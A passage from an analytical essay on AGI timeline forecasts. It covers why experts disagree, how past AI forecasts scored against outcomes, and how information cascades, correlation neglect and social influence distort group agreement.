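| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic staff estimated | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| The threshold is 32, as in the full model | 25 months | September 2028 |

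Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that developers who expected AI to help them had been less willing to join its study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But even these extremes are less than three years apart, so disagreements of several decades must have other causes.

Much of the rest comes from how far each person trusts the whole approach. In the same August update, the three authors gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

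| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and have seen much the same evidence. Their early dates are five months apart, but their late dates are 40 years apart. The previous December, Lifland had moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed and a possible shortage of training data. Anyone who thinks the method might be fundamentally wrong has to put some probability on very late dates, because if it is wrong, they have no trend from which to estimate when AGI will arrive.

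### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Economists have argued about whether their forecasts differ because they disagree about AI or about the economy. Karger and colleagues designed their study to separate these two explanations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the US economy twice, first overall and then assuming that AI had reached a particular level by 2030.

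The levels came from slow, moderate and rapid scenarios like LEAP's. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45% to the slow scenario and 13% to the rapid one.

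The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year around 2050, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario, in which machines beat people at most tasks. AI professionals expected 3% and 5.3%. Many people in AI would find 3.5% absurdly low for that scenario, but forecasts varied more within each group than between the groups. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop.

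A variance decomposition estimates how much of that disagreement comes from each source. Suppose two economists expect 2.5% growth normally and 4% in the rapid scenario. If one gives that scenario a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.65% and 2.95%. Now suppose both give it a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%. Their forecasts are then 2.6% and 3.6%, a much bigger gap. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run disagreement came mostly from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, as in the second example, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

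Experts may still disagree widely about AGI timelines. The scenarios stop at 2030, while the long-run forecasts go to 2050. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2070 could both choose the slow scenario for 2030, then forecast very different economies for 2050. Their disagreement about timing would then look like a disagreement about effects. The group of experts was also small, since only 3% of those invited completed the survey.

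Long timelines also don't always go with modest expectations. Erdil, whose timelines are much longer than Lifland's, wrote a 2024 paper with Tamay Besiroglu on "explosive" economic growth, far above anything in recent history. They gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor.

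## How accurate the forecasts have been, and who was too sure

People who forecast AGI have also forecast test scores, company revenue and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. We can now compare many of those forecasts with what happened and see which groups underestimated the speed of progress, which overestimated it, and which were too confident.

### How to score a probability

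A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen, and overconfident if only 60% of the things she calls 90% likely do. She is just as overconfident if 40% of the things she calls 10% likely happen, so someone who dismisses early AGI can be as overconfident as someone who is certain of it.

The most common way to grade a single forecast is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the stated probability, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives "AGI by the end of 2027" a 95% chance and another gives it 50%:

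| Forecast | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the true chance is *q*, the first forecaster should expect a score of 0.0025*q* + 0.9025(1 − *q*), or 0.9025 − 0.9*q*. That beats 0.25 only if *q* is above 72.5%. The expected score for any forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the better forecast is whichever is closer to the true chance, and 72.5% is halfway between 50% and 95%. Someone who thinks AGI by 2027 is only somewhat more likely than not should therefore expect a worse score from saying 95% than from saying 50%.

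A single outcome is a poor test of this. If the true chance were 60%, the 95% forecaster would get the better score 60% of the time, despite making the worse forecast. Calibration can only be judged over many questions, and AGI is only one question. Most of the forecast dates are also still in the future, and people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In the poll reported by Playtech, 22% of the researchers said it has.

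In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests three indirect tests of AGI forecasts: whether the same people forecast other AI advances well, whether their answers are consistent, and how much their predicted dates change. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Most of the record so far comes from such short-term questions.

### Surveys and contests up to 2023

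In the 2016 round of ESPAI, researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. When Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, he found six too early and six too late. The researchers had given even odds that AI would write a high school history essay by 2023, and he judged that it did so that year. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. AI had not beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, though they had been sure it would by then.

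The 2022 round used the same questions, but the answers were much less accurate. Nine of the milestones had been reached by 2023, all before the median forecast date, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had been reached before the survey went out. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027.

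The earliest median date in the 2022 round was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023, and the count of nine early and none late is less damning than it sounds. Better evidence is how many milestones arrived much earlier than expected. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would *ever* arrive before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance of arriving, and eight already had. However, ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early milestones, so these weren't nine separate mistakes.

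Alexander thinks the good round and the bad round may have the same explanation. Charles Platt observed that people tend to forecast human-level AI about 30 years away, whenever they make the forecast. Perhaps researchers pick a number of years that sounds right, such as six for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, and give the same number whenever someone asks. Someone who said "seven years" about school essays looks brilliant if they said it in 2016 and foolish if they said it in 2022. The two rounds were six years apart and the typical milestone date moved three years later, so the researchers were about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

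Forecasters in contests made similar errors. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was far out in the tail of their distributions.

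Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 also held up well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, fell at the 66th. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users were also well calibrated that year, while the superforecasters hired for the contest were too low again. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, reports that experts underestimated progress by more than forecasters did, so it is hard to rank the two groups from these contests.

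### The 2022 tournament

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

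| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave probabilities that were too low, and the superforecasters' were lower on every item. All four results depend on how quickly language models improve, so anyone who misjudged that would have missed all four. It is therefore safer to treat the table as one big surprise, which the experts considered about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the four results are independent.

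Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Questions about climate technology help explain why the experts weren't more accurate overall. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts may simply have expected more progress in every field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

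Individual forecasters in both groups did no better in the tournament than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI round, had already noted that political experts do worse than crude extrapolation. The survey's organizers hoped AI experts would do better because technical progress is often regular, but in this tournament a formula based on that regularity was at least as accurate as people were.

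### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The best test of how accurately people with short timelines forecast is a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited most of them through X and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the outcomes and checked the 80% intervals that some respondents gave, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

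| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
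| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans calling technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the five benchmarks, the intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, which is excellent. But only about a third of respondents gave intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% may be slightly too high.

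People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 39% of the time. But 90% of the group expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "later" forecasters expected it in the 2030s. We can't tell from this comparison whether someone who expects AGI in 2060 would have done as well.

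Some of the best-known people with short timelines took part. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo) out of 413. Only staff who agreed to share their names are listed, so others may have done worse. The three forecasters' worst results came from overestimating progress on SWE-bench and RE-Bench.

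LEAP's panel, which expects AGI much later, did worse. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its experts forecast the top score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump in ability was smaller than it looks, but the experts' median date for reaching 33% was still about five years too late.

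Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, a few months after publishing an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he reviewed his own forecasts and other people's. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey, who answered months before LEAP's panelists, had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. On this question, at least, a self-selected online group was much more accurate than a panel of carefully chosen experts.

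The 94% needs a small qualification, because scores from before and after the benchmark's June 2026 update may not be strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Judging by its forecasts of time horizons, LEAP's panel may have been too slow because it carefully extrapolated a trend that had already sped up. In April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what it would be by the end of the year, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had found in its first paper. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives about 7.5 hours, and Todd had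 predicted 6 hours.

Superforecasters didn't always give the latest dates. When LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, the superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2033. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. This falls short of beating them, and the human scores date from 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who expected an early AI win thought the test's design favored AI and that a win wouldn't mean much.

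### A famous problem, expected in 2054

The largest recent miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers answering ESPAI gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. That was 30 years away, which fits Platt's law. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours using thousands of AI agents in parallel (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also listed the Riemann hypothesis as resolved with AI.

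LEAP's experts did better, though they disagreed widely. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, the most optimistic quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and the most doubtful quarter put it at 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd, who expects AGI sooner than most people do, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthroughs in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

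These results bear on the debate over whether test scores carry over to real work. In mathematics they did within about a year, but mathematics is the most favorable case because a computer can often check a proof.

### Dates that came and went

Older forecasts have quite a different record. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 he wrote that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

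Some recent forecasts have also been wrong. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but six months later that was not true of the software industry as a whole.

Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. He doesn't list every claim, so this is an impression. A systematic list would be useful because people remember the boldest predictions of famous people and forget the ordinary ones.

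The leaders' most important predictions are still unresolved. Wladawsky-Berger notes that they expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and 2026 is nearly over.

### Revenue, attention and the economy

If forecasters simply underestimated everything about AI, correcting them would be easy. But they have made different mistakes on different kinds of question.

Almost everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue. The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey were close on benchmarks but expected about half the actual revenue at the end of 2025. The survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the right one was around $6.4 billion, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.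 Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, while Anthropic had about $65 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion that was too low. People who expect AGI soon are usually accused of the opposite, predicting test results well but overestimating usefulness. Todd, however, thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

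People interested in AI have most obviously overestimated how quickly the public would start paying attention to it. The typical forecaster thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. People who think about AI all day may find it hard to imagine how little everyone else thinks about it. Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now, and they were right.

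Forecasts of danger had a mixed record. In the same AI Digest survey, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, about AI's powers of persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

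### Wrong dates and excessive confidence

A forecaster can be wrong about the date without being overconfident. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045. One forecaster had a median of 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2060. Another had a median of 2042, with an 80% range from 2040 to 2044. The first forecaster's median was 15 years too early, but her range included 2045. The second was overconfident because his narrow range excluded 2045, even though his median was only three years too early.

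In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for SWE-bench was seven points too high, but 87% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained the outcome, so they overestimated progress without being overconfident. They underestimated revenue, and only 58% of their intervals contained the outcome, so on that question they were also overconfident. A miss on one question doesn't show that an individual is overconfident, since a fifth of well-calibrated 80% intervals will miss. One question is also only weak evidence about a group, because everyone was forecasting the same number and their misses were therefore not independent.

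The researchers ESPAI surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late, and they were far too sure of them. Simon's forecast was too early, and his wording left little room for doubt. Many company leaders have also given dates that were too early, but without probabilities we can't tell whether they were overconfident.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are much easier to judge. She listed five tasks AI probably would be able to do by the end of the year and five it probably wouldn't. She was about 80% confident in each forecast, so she expected one mistake in each list. The first list included solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several models achieved a perfect score, according to The Irish Times' *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* (2026). The second included writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would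 publish. This year's proofs make that forecast look like a mistake, which would be the one she expected in that list.

### What makes people too sure

Forecasters often report the uncertainty inside their model and forget that the model could be wrong. Suppose a trend model gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2032. If there is a 25% chance that the trend is irrelevant, in which case the chance of AGI in those years is only 10%, the overall probability is 70%. People with short timelines make this mistake when they extend a chart of time horizons and treat the spread of the lines as all their uncertainty. The mistake can push dates in either direction, as the AI Futures Project found in November 2026, when new data moved its forecast earlier by more than it had expected.

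Models that give late dates have the same weakness. In 2020 Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI with as much computing power as a human brain, and got a median of 2052. Her model was unusually careful and explicit, but two years later her median had moved to 2040. Alexander lists the reasons, including more impressive AI systems than she had expected, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and an overestimate of computing costs.

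A vivid story can also create confidence. A month-by-month account of how an AI company automates its own research is easier to picture than the statement that AGI might come by 2030, so it feels more likely. But each added detail is another way for the story to be wrong. Five independent steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening. Stories in which AI stalls can be just as vivid, with a stock market crash, angry voters and half-built data centers.

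Skeptics can also misuse the multiplication. If you list ten obstacles and give AI an 80% chance of overcoming each, you get an 11% chance of AGI. This is correct only if AI must overcome every obstacle and overcoming one doesn't change the odds of overcoming the others. In practice, a company may find a way around an obstacle, and one advance might remove several at once.

Forecasts also depend on which trend the forecaster chooses. Someone who wants an early date can use METR's horizons at 50% success, and someone who wants a late date can use the share of difficult office tasks that AI completes reliably, or national productivity. Most people choose sincerely, but the measure they find more meaningful is the one that supports their view. LEAP's experts seem to have used a respectable but outdated trend. Todd says that he often put his early forecasts halfway between the old trend and the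 new one, which felt prudent but made them too slow. He also misread percentages. Progress can be fast even while scores are low, because on a steady trend like the one he describes, going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

People also give past failures too much weight. Researchers who lived through the AI winters, or who know about Simon's chess prediction, have good reason to distrust confident dates. But a failed forecast from 1965 is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, and relying on it probably helped produce answers like 2054.

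Forecasters surprised by fast progress can overcorrect. While the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. Metaculus users did something similar on a larger scale. As Alexander recounts, their date for a weaker form of AGI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020. They then added back about 15 years for no clear reason, and cut them again in 2022.

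Slow feedback lets all of these habits survive. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2060 may retire before anyone can check. A three-year forecast can be checked soon, but the forecaster may keep pushing the date back each year without counting the earlier dates as misses. Even quick feedback doesn't help people who don't look for it. The researchers who thought in 2022 that AI would win at poker in 2027 could have learned from a newspaper that it already had.

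### Whether the record carries over to AGI

So far, accuracy on near-term questions appears to be little guide to who is right in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. Those estimates concerned catastrophe, not AGI dates, but the AI Digest survey found a similarly weak relationship between accuracy and timelines, at least among its respondents, most of whom expected HLMI by 2040.

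Forecasting a benchmark a year ahead depends mainly on picking the right trend. Forecasting when AGI will arrive also depends on how long the trend will last and how much the benchmark has to do with paid work, and the near-term questions test neither. Economists have trouble judging how long a trend will last even over far shorter periods. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a New York Fed analysis of decades of professional forecasts, which found that forecasters were quite accurate about the near future but overconfident a year or two out.

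The direction of the errors is still informative, but how much it should change a forecast depends on the reasons for that forecast. Anyone who expected AGI in 2050 because they thought AI would still be struggling with hard mathematics in 2030 has lost that reason and should choose an earlier date. The errors do much less to weaken the case of someone like Ege Erdil, who expects rapid progress on benchmarks and slow progress at real work. The revenue figures count somewhat against his view, but they don't show that AI can do whole jobs.

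Applying a correction factor to everybody would also be a mistake. Todd's rule, that company leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as they claim, is based on products and test results over 18 months. It would turn an executive's promise of AGI in three years into a forecast of three to nine years, but nobody knows whether the rule holds for something no company has ever built.

The tournament's next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters gave it 1%.

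## How beliefs spread in a group and why agreement can mislead

Because accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to who is right about AGI, many people look at how many informed people agree. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of AGI before 2035, and ten people tell you they expect it. You guess that each would be 1.5 times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. If all ten reached their view independently, your estimate should rise to 96%. If one worked it out and the other nine repeated her answer, it should rise only to 39%. You would hear the same ten statements in both cases, and the nine could have repeated her answer without being dishonest or lazy.

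### Following the people who answered first

In an information cascade, people answer in turn until it makes sense for each new person to follow the earlier answers, whatever her own evidence suggests. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer her tip from her choice. His own tip favors B and cancels hers out, so he relies on the 51% chance and also goes to A. He would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position as he was, as is everyone after her, so all 100 people go to A.

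*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often such a group ends up wrong. The model applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. People hear the earlier answers but not the reasons for them, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

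Ann answers first and follows her evidence. Bob can work out what her evidence was. If his own agrees with it, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, he tosses the coin. That leaves three possibilities:

| Ann's and Bob's answers | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Both have good evidence (36%), or only Ann does and the coin sends Bob her way (12%) | 48% |
| Both wrong | Both have misleading evidence (16%), or only Ann does and the coin sends Bob her way (12%) | 28% |
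| One of each | Their evidence conflicts and the coin sends Bob the other way | 24% |

If Ann and Bob agree, Carol should join them even when her own evidence points the other way. Ann's evidence cancels out Carol's, and Bob probably had evidence for his answer too, so the combined evidence favors it. Dan, who comes next, knows that Carol would have given this answer regardless of her evidence, so he learns nothing from it and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob disagree, their answers cancel out, and Carol and Dan are in the same position Ann and Bob were in.

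The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with a probability of 28/(28 + 48), or about 37%. When the evidence is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

Groups also settle quickly. The chance that ten people go by without a cascade is less than 0.1%.

A cascade can include a thousand people and contain little more information than Ann and Bob had, so hearing everyone else's answers barely improves on the 40% error rate of someone relying only on her own evidence. If 25 people instead wrote down their answers privately and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 15% of the time.

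A slightly better-informed first speaker makes this worse. If Ann's evidence is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Bob defers to her at once, everyone else follows, and the group is wrong 39% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces the problem. It would also help if people with balanced information always followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, as the group would then be wrong only 31% of the time.

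There is some evidence of this behavior outside the models. The 2021 review describes patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In a field experiment, professional traders in Chicago followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

Cascades are much less likely when people can give finely graded answers. If Carol can say 2034 instead of 2036, even weak evidence will shift her date a little, and Dan can learn from the shift. The exception is when only an exactly right answer is rewarded, as in Banerjee's model, because then nobody gains by moving slightly away from a popular answer. A group that exchanges full probability distributions is therefore fairly safe from cascades, but asking only whether people have "short" or "long" timelines brings back the risk by reducing the date to a choice between two options. Sharing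 the evidence itself is even safer than sharing distributions, since a large enough group that can see all of it will eventually reach the right answer.

Cascades also break easily, because everyone in one knows that it started from very little evidence. A single piece of public evidence, even one weaker than each person's private evidence, can make people use their own information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public evidence, and 98% of the time with about ten releases of public evidence along the way.

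### Fifty people who read the same chart

People can answer at the same moment, without hearing one another, and still not be independent, because they learned from the same source. Suppose *n* people forecast a date, each person's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of their average comes from adding *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², then dividing by *n*²:

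σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The average of *m* independent people has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

As the group grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size is worth at most two independent people. Real groups don't meet the formula's assumptions that everyone is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, but it shows roughly how quickly extra people stop helping.

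Suppose fifty forecasters start from the same trend chart, which is typically off by five years, and each adds an independent error of about the same size. Half of the variance is then shared, so *r* is 0.5. Their forecasts will scatter by about five years around the average. An outsider who treated them as independent would divide five by the square root of fifty and conclude that the average was accurate to within about eight months. The average would actually be off by about five years, because every forecast contains the chart's error and averaging doesn't cancel it out.

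You can't detect this from the forecasts alone, because the chart's error shifts them all together. To estimate *r*, you would need the same people's forecasts on many questions with known answers, to see whether they tend to err in the same direction.

Many people don't correct for shared sources even when they have all the information they need to do so. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer. This second group knew how the averages were calculated, so they could recover the original four estimates and should have given the same answers as the first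 group.

In one task, the true answer was 10,000 and A's number was 2,543, far below the other three. The four original numbers averaged 7,232, which was also the median guess of people who saw them separately. People who saw the averages had a median guess of 6,200, because A's low number was part of everything they saw. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. The error makes beliefs move too far in whichever direction the shared source moves. If a popular forecast moved from 2034 to 2030, someone who came across it in five places would shift too far toward 2030, and too far back if the forecaster later reversed the change.

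Most participants corrected for the overlap either almost completely or hardly at all. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task but didn't reduce the error. Simplifying the problem did reduce it. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 in the main experiment and 0 in a version with only two computers. The error also largely disappeared when the same people worked through both the separate numbers and the averages, which drew their attention to the overlap. Double counting is probably worse outside the laboratory, where people don't have a diagram showing who read what.

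### Seeing other people's estimates

People often revise their forecasts after hearing what others think. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders the authorities registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between attempts, students saw nothing, the group's average or everyone's answers, depending on the question.

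When students could see other people's answers, their own answers became much more similar, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The correct answer ended up nearer the edge of their range, and the students became more confident.

A simple identity helps to explain this. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and three people who had forecast different dates each move halfway toward the group's average:

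| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 2028, 2032, 2045 | 2031.5, 2033.5, 2040 |
| Average forecast | 2035 | 2035 |
| Members' average squared error | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 52.7 | 13.2 |
| Squared error of the average | 25 | 25 |

The members' forecasts have become more accurate on average, so some extra confidence is reasonable. The group's average forecast is exactly as wrong as before, but an outsider would see closer agreement and might trust that average more. After another round like this, 2040 would be outside the range of the group's forecasts.

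Other researchers have found that influence can make a group's estimates more accurate. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes an experiment in which people made estimates and then revised them, either alone or after seeing the answers of others in a network. The group's average became more accurate in decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, but it was as likely to get worse as better in centralized ones, where a few people had far more influence than the rest.

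Becker (2018) explains why in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. If everyone has equal influence and moves the same fraction of the way toward the others, the average doesn't change, as in the table. But people with more accurate answers tend to revise them less, as Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) found in the Zurich data in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. The less accurate people move more, which pulls the average toward the truth.

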